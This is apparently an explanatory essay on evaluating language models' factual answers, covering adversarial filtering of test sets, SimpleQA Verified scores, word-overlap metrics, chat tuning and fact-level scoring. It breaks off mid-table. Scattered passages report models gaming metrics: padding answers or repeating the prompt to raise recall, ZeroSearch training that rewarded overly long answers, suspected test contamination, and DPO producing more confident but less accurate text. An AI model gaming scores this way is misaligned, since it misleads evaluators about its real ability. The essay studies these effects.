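Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, reported scores before and after filtering. They took four existing test sets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. To remove the items that were easy for one model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations and dropped the items that the classifiers usually got right. They did this with each of 18 models and tested all 18 on every resulting set.

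Filtering lowered nearly every model's scores, and filtering with a stronger model lowered them more. On MNLI, one of the sentence sets, most models scored 80 to 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, and guessing would score about 33 percent.

Filtering a question set with a model also disadvantaged that model the most. Models typically dropped several places in the ranking on sets filtered with themselves, except for the weakest, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. The ranking of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering. On the hardest sets, all the scores were so close that a few items could change the order.

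Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same bias in ANLI, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another. People wrote its questions, which makes it more like SimpleQA, and they tried to fool a particular model while seeing its answers. In the two rounds where that model was RoBERTa-Large, it scored clearly below chance, while most other models scored around chance.

None of these tests was closed-book, and the models were small by current standards, so the effect may differ in size on SimpleQA. It is very likely to be in the same direction, because the arithmetic for models A and B doesn't depend on the task.

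### Why filtering collects bad questions

Questions with wrong references also pass this kind of filter easily, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong references, and a model gets 90 percent of the other 970 right. It fails 97 good questions and all 30 bad ones. If the writers keep only the questions it fails, bad questions make up 24 percent of the new set, up from 3 percent.

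Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the filter model, the less the five people who had labelled each item in the two sentence sets agreed about the items that remained. Simple accuracy treats the majority label as the only right answer, so part of a low score on such a set comes from disagreement among the labellers. That disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since some items are ambiguous and others are just difficult.

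Another way to make a test hard is to start from a problem with a known solution and hide parts of the solution in a longer context, as Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) do in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*. The best models got only about 40 to 60 percent of the resulting problems right. These problems involve long documents, code and arithmetic, where extra steps add difficulty. A question such as "In what year was Motavita founded?" has no steps to hide, which may be why the builders of closed-book sets still rely on filtering.

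### SimpleQA Verified

Researchers at Google cleaned up SimpleQA and cut it to 1,000 questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports how each step changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score. SimpleQA's F-score combines "overall correct" with "correct given attempted" and does not measure word overlap.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
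| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove very similar questions | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that three other models all answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

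The original set was repetitive. For instance, it had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that knew little about Colombia could lose up to 2.7 points. A third of all answers were dates.

To find bad reference answers, Haas and colleagues compared the sources with answers from models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer, and 44 whose numerical answers differed too much between sources. These made up 12 percent of the 1,218 questions they checked, four times the original estimate of 3 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Haas and colleagues searched more widely for conflicts and had earlier favoured questions that models got wrong, which are more likely to be faulty.

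The original grading rules marked some numerical answers wrong for differing slightly from a correct reference. The reference gave the official number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,578, so one model's answer of 2,111,532 was marked wrong. The new rules allow a margin of about 1 percent for medium-sized numbers and 5 percent for very large ones, but none for small counts. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised Gemini's score by 1.9 points.

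The new references are suitable only for an LLM judge. For example, the stored answer for the longitude of Lilongwe is "33.7738 (acceptable range: anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022)". A model that answers "33.7738" is exactly right, but its word F1 against the whole string is 0.22.

Cleaning made the set easier, so Haas and colleagues made it harder again by dropping 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 2.8 points, although the model had not changed. In earlier steps, when choosing among similar questions, they had also preferred ones that all three models got wrong.

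The effect on other models roughly matches what Phang and colleagues would predict. Compared with the original SimpleQA, GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower, Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 lower and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.4 lower, all statistically significant differences. GPT-4o was one of the three filter models, and the two Claude models are successors of another filter model. But scores for the successors of Gemini 2.0 Flash changed little, and the other steps also altered the mix of questions, so filtering may not fully explain the effect.

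Haas and colleagues mention that models get nearly everything right when they can use tools such as web search, a result that resembles the Wiki2023 comparison. The questions are therefore answerable and the judge accepts correct answers, so low closed-book scores on this set come mainly from facts the models can't recall.

### Scores up to 2026

Closed-book scores have risen quickly, though unevenly. The table gives the share of SimpleQA Verified questions that each model answered correctly. The 2025 figures come from Haas and colleagues, except the one for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind (2025) published. The 2026 figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese models.

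| Model | Year of report | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 19.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 72.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 36.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 75.6% |

With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are statistically tied. The gap between them and Gemini 3.1 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

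Scores also depend on reasoning effort. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 45.0 percent when it answers without reasoning first and 57.9 percent at maximum reasoning effort. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash goes from 23.1 to 34.1 percent. The extra reasoning adds no new facts to the model, so at least some of the questions it misses without reasoning concern facts it can recall with more effort.

A model can also score low because it declines to answer. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5 percent of the questions and got 54.1 percent of those right. GPT-5 attempted nearly all the questions and was right at about the same rate. Part of the rise in score from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 may therefore come from guessing more often.

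The research group Epoch AI runs the test itself and has tried to remove this difference. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the questions when given only the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. It retired its older scores, which partly measured how cautious a model was.

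Scores on a public question set can also be too high. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified, meaning that its training data included the test questions. If so, its score partly reflects memorization of the test.

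## Why chat tuning tends to raise word recall and lower word precision

A base model given a few examples with short answers and then asked "Where are One Direction from?" will probably write something like "London" and stop. A chat-tuned model given only the question is more likely to write "One Direction are from London, England". If the reference answer is "London, England", the longer answer doubles word recall and cuts word precision by two thirds, even if both models have learned the same facts.

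### Where the extra words come from

A base model imitates the short answers in its few-shot prompt. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write that chat tuning, through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, encourages long, conversational responses to some degree, which causes problems in tasks that need a short, exact answer. People also tend to prefer longer responses, choosing the longer of two 65 percent of the time in the Chatbot Arena data that Chang and colleagues used.

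In one answer collected by Adlakha and colleagues, most of the extra words repeat the question. The question asks at which theatre the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, and the reference is "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca, a model tuned on example responses that GPT-3 generated, named the theatre in a sentence of 24 words, or 20 without articles, which word F1 ignores. Eleven of the 20 repeat the question, three name the theatre, and six add the composer's name and the city. Word recall is 1, precision is 0.15 and F1 is 0.26. Dropping the name and the city would raise F1 only to 0.35, so most of the loss comes from restating the question.

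A model may also list several candidate answers. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this enumerating and describe it as an attempt to cover the correct answer. In one of their examples, the question is what costumes some teenagers are forced to wear, and the reference is "Bunny costumes". The model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", which includes the right animal but shares no word with the reference.

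### How the scores depend on length

Suppose the answer has L words, the reference has r words, and they share k words. Then:

Precision = k / L

Recall = k / r

F1 = 2k / (L + r)

The length of the answer appears in the formulas for precision and F1, but not in the one for recall. Adding words to an answer can raise k or leave it unchanged, so recall can't fall.

Now suppose the model adds *a* words, of which *m* match words in the reference that the answer didn't already cover. F1 becomes 2(k + m) / (L + a + r). It rises if m/a is greater than k/(L + r), which is half the old F1, and falls if m/a is smaller. Precision rises only if m/a is greater than k/L, the old precision.

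Going from "London" to the full sentence adds five words, and only "England" matches, so m/a is 0.2. This is less than half the old F1, which is 0.33, so F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.50 even though recall doubles. The shorter phrase "from London, England" adds two words, one of which matches, so m/a is 0.5. This is more than 0.33, so F1 rises to 0.80 even though precision falls from 1 to 0.67.

Once the answer contains the whole reference, k can't grow, and every extra word lowers both precision and F1. How quickly they fall depends on the length of the reference. The table gives the scores of such answers for references of two words (about the average in Natural Questions) and eleven words (about the average in TopiOCQA).

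| Words in the answer | Precision, 2-word reference | F1, 2-word reference | Precision, 11-word reference | F1, 11-word reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

A 25-word answer, an ordinary sentence or two, gets an F1 of 0.15 or 0.61 depending only on how much the reference says.

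A chat-tuned model writes a new answer rather than adding words to the base model's answer, and the new one may use a different name for the same thing or give a different fact. The arithmetic explains why recall tends to rise, but it doesn't guarantee that recall will rise.

### What this means for BLEU and ROUGE

The various BLEU and ROUGE scores respond differently to the same extra words.

| Score | From "London" to the full sentence | Effect of adding more words at the end |
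|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.50 to 1.00 | Never lowers it |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 1.00 to 0.33 | Lowers it unless the new words match more often than the old ones |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.67 to 0.50 | Lowers it unless the share of new words that match exceeds half the current F1 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0 to 0.33 | Lowers it once the answer contains all the reference's bigrams |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.67 to 0.50 | As for ROUGE-1 F1, but matching words must be in the reference's order |
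| BLEU-1 | 0.37 to 0.33 | Raises it until the answer is as long as the reference, then works as for precision |

ROUGE-2 is an exception in this example because "London" has no bigrams. Its score starts at zero, so a longer answer can't lower it. Papers use different values of the weight β, so two of them could report opposite effects of chat tuning on "ROUGE-L" from the same answers.

While an answer is shorter than the reference, BLEU's brevity penalty is so steep that adding even a word that matches nothing raises BLEU-1. With a two-word reference, this stops once the answer reaches two words. After that, BLEU-1 is k/L, so it falls as chat answers get longer. BLEU-4 behaves similarly if the reference has at least four words. If a 25-word answer contains an 11-word reference as one unbroken phrase, word precision is 0.44 and BLEU-4 is 0.40.

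Kwok and colleagues also used both metrics to score answers to questions about tables. ROUGE followed the same pattern as accuracy, while BLEU was much less consistent. They attribute this to BLEU's emphasis on exact n-gram precision, which penalizes answers heavily when the reference is short.

### Four instruction-following models

Adlakha and colleagues measured the effect on Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. The models answered questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TopiOCQA. Each prompt had a one-sentence instruction, four or eight Wikipedia passages found by a search program, and the question or conversation, but no example answers.

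The comparison model was FiD, the search system that gives short answers. It has only 220 million parameters, but it was trained separately for each question set, so it had learned the style of the reference answers. The table gives word F1 and word recall in percent.

| Model | Natural Questions: F1 | Recall | HotpotQA: F1 | Recall | TopiOCQA: F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.93 | 54.45 | 60.16 | 60.55 | 58.52 | 61.64 |
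| Flan-T5 | 50.62 | 54.03 | 71.14 | 71.28 | 43.17 | 52.54 |
| Alpaca | 19.50 | 48.82 | 33.45 | 57.53 | 26.72 | 43.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.22 | 57.98 | 22.49 | 66.77 | 34.32 | 67.39 |
| Llama-2 chat | 9.78 | 59.28 | 15.15 | 69.75 | 22.79 | 61.40 |

Llama-2 has the lowest F1 of the five models on Natural Questions, 44 points below FiD's, but the highest recall, 5 points above FiD's. Its exact-match score is 0.64 percent, compared with 46.57 percent for FiD.

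Instruction tuning doesn't lower word precision by itself. Flan-T5's instruction tuning included short-answer questions from two of these sets, and its F1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA is within four points of its recall, as FiD's is. The large gaps between recall and F1 appear in the three models that write longer answers, in sentences.

The comparison doesn't include average word precision, but F1 and recall give a rough estimate of it. On Natural Questions, the figures imply a precision of about 53 percent for FiD, 12 for Alpaca, 9 for GPT-3.5 and 5 for Llama-2. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of answer length to reference length, which is about 11 for Llama-2. With references of about two words, its typical answer would have been about 24 words long. These estimates treat averages as if they came from a single answer, so they show only the order of magnitude.

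TopiOCQA has longer references than Natural Questions, and they affect F1 as the formulas predict. GPT-3.5's F1 is more than twice as high on TopiOCQA, whereas FiD's is less than five points higher.

Most of the additional words were relevant, not random padding. In a separate test, Adlakha and colleagues gave the models a passage that contained the answer and measured "K-Precision", the share of an answer's words that appear in the passage. On Natural Questions, K-Precision was 69 percent for Llama-2 and 94 percent for Flan-T5. A model can therefore take most of its words from a relevant source and still have very low word precision against a two-word reference.

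This study can't show what chat tuning does to a single model, because it compares Llama-2 with FiD rather than with Llama-2's own base version. FiD has a different design, about one thirtieth of the parameters and up to 100 passages per question. The models also had passages to copy from, so the test was not closed-book.

### Recall agrees with people better than F1

To find out which metric to trust, Adlakha and colleagues had four graduate students judge 1,200 answers, 100 for each model on each question set. The researchers used only questions for which the search had found the right passage. Two students judged each answer and agreed 92 percent of the time, and a third settled disagreements. The students accepted 961 answers and rejected 239.

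| Metric | Average for correct answers | Average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Word F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Word recall | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.13 |

The median correct answer had a recall of 1 and an F1 of only 0.33. If an evaluator accepted every answer with an F1 of at least 0.5, only 39 percent of the correct answers would pass. (The paper later calls 39 percent the false negative rate, but that rate is about 61 percent.)

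Of the 961 correct answers, 448 had an F1 of 0.3 or lower. The most common reason, in 60.81 percent of these cases, was that the answer was more elaborate than the reference, as in the theatre example. Recall fixes this problem. The next most common reason, at 10.81 percent, was an open-ended question, where recall helps little. Asked what the Watergate scandal was, Flan-T5 described a political scandal in Nixon's administration that led to the president's resignation. The reference instead describes clandestine and often illegal activities by members of the administration. The two share only a few words, such as "was", "of" and "Nixon", so recall is about 0.27, close to the average for wrong answers.

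Adlakha and colleagues then computed Spearman's rank correlation between each metric and the human judgements over all 1,200 answers. The table gives these correlations multiplied by 100.

| Metric | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 67.5 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 61.4 |
| Word recall | 60.0 |
| BEM, a trained classifier | 53.7 |
| Containment | 52.5 |
| METEOR | 48.2 |
| Word F1 | 47.3 |
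| ROUGE-L | 45.9 |
| Word precision | 43.9 |
| BERTScore F1 | 31.9 |
| Exact match | 27.3 |

Word recall correlates better with human verdicts than every other overlap metric does, and better than BERTScore and BEM, which compare meaning. The correlations for finely graded scores are somewhat too low because people gave only two verdicts. A metric with a different value for every answer could reach a correlation of at most about 69 here. That limit doesn't explain why F1's correlation is 13 points lower than recall's.

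BLEU was not among the metrics. Word precision is its closest relative in the table, and it is near the bottom.

Llama-2 is a clear case of a model that needs its own score ceiling. If we use the four-model averages as floor and ceiling, its F1 of 9.78 percent on Natural Questions gives an estimated share of correct answers slightly below zero, so its correct answers must score far below the average. The same calculation with recall gives a more believable 59 percent.

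### The same model before and after tuning

The cleanest test of the claim would be to ask a base model and its chat-tuned version the same closed-book questions and report word precision and word recall separately. Such results are rare. The closed-book test in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses the best F1 score against any short reference, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 on two closed-book sets, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, but they judged answer quality with AlignScore, a trained model, rather than word overlap.

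The best available substitute is *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It tested 31 models on 2,000 closed-book questions based on Wikidata, a database of facts, using the same prompts for every model. It scored the answers by exact match and by containment, a strict form of recall that requires the whole reference. An answer that passes containment but fails exact match must have extra words, so the gap between the two scores measures how often correct answers were padded.

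The table gives the results in percent for nine base models and their tuned versions, with the base model's score first in each cell. Vicuna is a chat-tuned version of LLaMA.

| Models | No examples: exact match | No examples: containment | Ten examples: exact match | Ten examples: containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, Vicuna | 14.65 → 24.65 | 35.20 → 33.25 | 35.05 → 31.00 | 36.75 → 34.65 |
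| LLaMA-13B, Vicuna | 21.35 → 32.95 | 39.95 → 35.15 | 41.20 → 38.40 | 42.95 → 41.15 |
| LLaMA-33B, Vicuna | 27.25 → 34.30 | 46.55 → 44.15 | 48.90 → 44.00 | 51.10 → 48.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 23.60 → 10.85 | 30.05 → 25.10 | 30.45 → 22.45 | 32.25 → 25.20 |
| Falcon-40B | 26.55 → 21.95 | 30.90 → 40.25 | 42.25 → 40.00 | 43.80 → 41.85 |
| Falcon-180B | 44.90 → 39.95 | 47.45 → 47.10 | 53.45 → 49.30 | 55.00 → 51.60 |
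| MPT-7B | 3.45 → 3.55 | 30.35 → 30.40 | 30.45 → 27.85 | 31.55 → 29.60 |
| MPT-30B | 25.30 → 19.05 | 35.00 → 33.50 | 36.05 → 31.50 | 37.75 → 33.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.45 → 26.00 | 29.25 → 29.30 | 40.75 → 27.20 | 42.60 → 30.75 |

Without examples in the prompt, Falcon-40B fits the claim well, since tuning lowers its exact match by about 5 points and raises containment by more than 9. But it is the only one of the nine with a clear rise in containment. In the LLaMA models, tuning raises exact match and lowers containment. Yuan and colleagues explain that base models tend to write verbose answers when they have no examples to follow. Vicuna's answers are shorter, so chat tuning probably raises word precision in this case.

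With ten examples, the base models give short answers, and the gap between containment and exact match is 0.3 to 2 points wider after tuning in all nine pairs. The increase is small because the examples keep the tuned models brief too. Containment is lower after tuning in every pair. Some later work, including *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), also finds that base models recall facts better than their tuned versions.

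Readers most often see a base model given examples compared with a tuned model given none. In the table, exact match falls in all nine such pairs, by 8 to 27 points. Containment also falls in all nine, but by much less, from 1 to 13 points. This strongly supports the claim that tuned models add words and so lose precision, but it does not support the claim that their recall rises. Average word recall could still rise, because it also counts partial matches, and long wrong answers contain more of them.

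Yu and colleagues report that word recall (ROUGE-1) fell from 0.45 to 0.31 after DPO, and word precision fell from 0.29 to 0.24. Both also fell on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Dividing recall by precision suggests that the answers shrank from about 1.5 to 1.3 times the length of the references. Shorter answers would explain the lower recall but should have raised precision, so something else, such as a change in content or style, must also have reduced the overlap. The starting model was already chat-tuned and the references are long, so this is weak evidence about the effect of chat-tuning a base model.

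İrsoy and colleagues compared 18 base models with their tuned versions on 21 tasks, always with examples in the prompt. The base version had the higher average score in nine pairs and the tuned version in the other nine. They also built intermediate models by averaging the two versions' weights in different proportions. In 17 of the 18 pairs, some mixture scored higher than both versions, usually one close to an equal mix. The average score covers multiple-choice tasks as well as written answers, so it can't show how much of the gain came from shorter answers.

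### How a model can raise recall without knowing more

Extra words never lower recall, so a model can raise it by writing more. Schwöbel and colleagues saw this in a closed-book test with true-or-false questions. The prompt said that valid answers were "True" or "False" and asked whether garlic and onion are in the same family. Two models repeated the prompt in their answers. One of them wrongly answered "False" but still got a recall of 1 because the repeated instruction contains the word "True". Another model answered "False True", which also has perfect recall.

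Training can teach a model to write longer answers. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trains language models to use search, and in early experiments it rewarded answers that matched the reference. The paper reports that the model learned to write excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. It calls the reward exact match, but such answers would be rewarded only if the check was whether they contained the reference. Switching to word F1, which falls with every extra word, reduced the problem.

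*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a similar weakness in checklist training, where an LLM judge rewards a response for each required item it covers. A response can cover the list and still contain a lot of poor material, so the paper proposes a reward that combines coverage with the share of the response's statements that are both necessary and correct.

Even F1 can reward a model for hedging. Suppose a model's best guess is right 30 percent of the time and its next-best guess 20 percent, and the two guesses are equally long and share no words. Giving only the best guess results in an average F1 of 0.30. Giving both raises average recall from 0.30 to 0.50. Precision is one half whenever either guess is right, so F1 is two-thirds in those cases and 0.33 on average. Giving both guesses raises average F1 whenever the second is more than half as likely to be right as the first.

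Recall also ignores negation, as in the sentence denying that One Direction are from London. Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that models tend to answer with affirmative statements. In their data, wrong answers had an average recall of 0.23, so such cases can't have been common. They could become more common if developers trained or selected models for high recall.

Longer answers do not always have higher recall. Zhang and colleagues compared concise and wordy answers from the same models, and on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, recall was 27.61 points lower for the wordy ones. The models were also less certain when they wrote more. Difficult questions probably lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, and the mistakes can lower recall more than the few extra matches from length raise it.

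### Asking for a short answer

A prompt that asks for brevity can remove much of the difference between base and tuned models. Evaluators often make this request by including examples with brief answers. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) gives chat-tuned models two such examples before each closed-book question to control verbosity.

Yuan and colleagues found that a single example raised the exact-match score of the tuned Falcon-40B from 21.95 to 38.85 percent, while containment rose only from 40.25 to 40.75. The model gave about as many correct answers as before, but far fewer had extra words. InstructGPT changed in the same way when given examples on NQ-Open.

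An instruction to be brief works less reliably on its own. Zhang and colleagues told 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if possible. All the reference answers had at most three tokens, and any model answer with more than three counted as verbose. By this strict standard, 13.62 percent of Llama-3-70B's answers and 74.19 percent of Mistral-7B's were verbose. Most of these questions came with long documents, so the rates may differ for closed-book questions.

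Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a smaller successor to the HELM benchmark suite, gives models examples and tells them that following the format is critical. Some models still lose marks for correct answers because their responses are too chatty. Stanford CRFM defends the penalty by arguing that format matters when a program reads the output, though not when a person does.

Limits on length are riskier. Fadeeva and colleagues stopped closed-book answers after 20 tokens, which is enough for a model that follows the five short examples in the prompt. But an answer that begins by restating the question might be cut off before it gives the requested information. Alpaca's sentence about *Big Fish* hasn't named the theatre after 17 words, so cutting it there would reduce its recall from 1 to 0.

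Instructions in the prompt can change recall more than the choice of model does. Adlakha and colleagues repeated their test but also asked the models to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 57.98 to 34.10 percent and Llama-2's from 59.28 to 44.03. Even when the right passage was among those supplied, GPT-3.5 declined to answer 39 percent of the time.

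## True and false facts before and after chat tuning

Word precision doesn't measure whether the text a chat-tuned model adds is true, so researchers have to check the facts directly. They mostly do this with longer answers, such as biographies, because a two-word answer contains little to check.

### Scoring an answer fact by fact

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured the fact precision of biographies. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific claims, and because Wikipedia covers many people well enough to check them. The method has four steps:

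1. Ask the model "Tell me a bio of" a person, and set aside replies that decline to answer.
2. Split the biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each.
3. Look for each fact in Wikipedia and mark it as supported, not supported or irrelevant.
4. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts, and average the results over all the biographies.

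Suppose a model writes "Ringo Starr is an English drummer, born in Leeds in 1940". The sentence contains four facts, and only the birthplace is wrong (he was born in Liverpool), so its fact precision is 3/4. Marking the whole sentence wrong would hide the three correct facts. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

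Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent and ChatGPT 58.3 percent. Checking one biography cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the process. A program retrieves Wikipedia passages, and a language model classifies each fact as true or false. The best automatic variant for these two models came within 1.4 points of the human scores.

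Some facts that FActScore labels false are true but missing from the Wikipedia article it uses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had people check 786 facts using the whole internet, and FActScore's labels matched theirs on only 70 percent. For example, FActScore rejected the fact that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because the article on one of the film's actors doesn't mention it.

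### Why recall needs a target number of facts

A model can get a perfect FActScore by stating a single correct fact. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that omits how she returned to the line of succession.

No complete list exists of what a biography should include, so the developers of SAFE, a fact-checking program from 2024 that uses Google Search, chose a target number of facts instead. *VERISCORE* (2024) adopts their score, F1@K. If an answer contains N facts, S of them true, and a good answer should contain at least K true facts, then:

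Recall@K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K is the harmonic mean of recall@K and fact precision, which is S / N. When S is at most K, this simplifies to 2S / (N + K). This is the formula for word F1, with true facts in place of matching words and K in place of the reference length. Recall@K measures how many true facts an answer contains, but not how important they are, so a biography of Mary I with K true facts about her clothes would have perfect recall.

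Choosing K means judging how much readers want to know. *VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of facts in all the tested models' answers to a given type of question. Adding wordy models to the comparison can therefore raise K, which favours wordy models.

### Llama-2 biographies at each stage of tuning

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) counted true and false facts before and after each stage of chat tuning. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama-2 on 3,200 human-written responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The fine-tuned model then wrote four responses to each of about 20,000 new instructions and rated them itself. The researchers paired the highest-rated response to each instruction with the lowest-rated one and used the pairs for DPO.

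They asked each version for biographies of the 183 people Min and colleagues used, and scored the biographies with the automatic FActScore. They also tested Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat-tuned version. The table gives the average number of facts per biography. The F1@K columns are estimates calculated from those averages.

| Llama-2 70B | True facts | False facts | FActScore | F1@32 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
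| Base model, five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| After preference optimisation | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 5.8 true facts and 13.3 false ones, and preference optimisation added another 3.5 and 8.2. About 30 percent of the facts added at each step were true, well below the base model's 53 percent, so precision fell while the number of true facts rose. The results for these biographies fit the claim that chat tuning raises recall and lowers precision.

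Whether the tuned answers are better overall depends on K. The base model scores higher than Llama-2-Chat at K = 32, about the same at K = 43, and lower at K = 64. As with word F1, adding facts raises F1@K if the share of them that are true is more than half the current score. Llama-2-Chat's biographies contain 38 more facts than the base model's, and 21 percent of these additional facts are true. That is less than half the base model's score at K = 32 (0.50) but more than half its score at K = 64 (0.33).

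These F1@K values are approximations. Researchers normally calculate F1@K for each answer and then average, as in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A biography of a famous person might contain 50 true facts, but recall@32 counts only 32 of them, so the wordier models' actual scores are probably lower than these estimates.

The base model's prompt also included five examples, and longer examples might have led to longer biographies with more errors. The two tuning stages are easier to compare with each other because neither model received examples.

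Biographies may be an unfavourable case for chat tuning. Lin, Gao and colleagues also tested 241 fact-based instructions from Alpaca Eval, a set of general requests. On these, preference optimisation added 6.2 true facts and 5.6 false ones, and FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.6 percent. On 141 knowledge questions from FAVA, it added 6.9 true facts and only 1.0 false ones, but FActScore fell slightly, from 54.4 to 52.9 percent, because it averages the precision of each answer instead of pooling the facts. The researchers don't report base-model results for either set, so the full effect of chat tuning on them is unknown.

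### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Lin, Gao and colleagues propose two causes for the additional false facts. The first is that human-written responses contain facts the model never learned. Training on these responses may teach the model to state such facts whether or not it knows them.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, using biographies of 500 people for training and the usual 183 for testing. The base model wrote some of the training biographies from memory and others with Wikipedia passages provided. Those written with passages were more accurate but included facts the model couldn't recall. All the tuned models answered without passages.

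| Llama-2 7B | True facts | False facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Base model, with passages | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies with passages | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO, preferring the more accurate of two biographies from memory | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO, preferring biographies with passages to those from memory | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

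The models did worse when trained on better-informed biographies. For supervised fine-tuning, the difference is only 2.2 points, which could be partly chance with 183 people. The DPO result is much stronger. When training rewarded the better-informed biographies, the model wrote about 11 more false facts and slightly fewer true ones than after fine-tuning on the same kind of biography. DPO apparently made its writing sound better informed without giving it more information.

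The 70-billion-parameter model gave a similar result. Lin, Gao and colleagues identified 1,013 of the 3,200 training instructions as requests for facts and replaced the human responses to these with the base model's own. After fine-tuning on these responses, the model wrote biographies with 19.9 true facts and 19.5 false ones, compared with 21.1 and 26.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. Precision also improved by 2.8 points on the Alpaca Eval questions, but it did not improve on FAVA.

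### Rewards that favour longer answers

The second proposed cause is the reward in preference optimisation. The model rated its own responses on qualities such as relevance, coverage and usefulness, and more detailed responses tended to score higher. After DPO, its biographies were 22 percent longer and its responses to Alpaca Eval were 64 percent longer.

To test this, Lin, Gao and colleagues created a second set of preference pairs for fact-based instructions. A program checked the facts in each response against Wikipedia, and the response with the larger share of correct facts was marked as preferred. The researchers trained models on the ordinary pairs, the factuality pairs or both. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's responses on Alpaca Eval to those of the model trained in the ordinary way.

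| Fine-tuning data and preference pairs | True facts | False facts | FActScore | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
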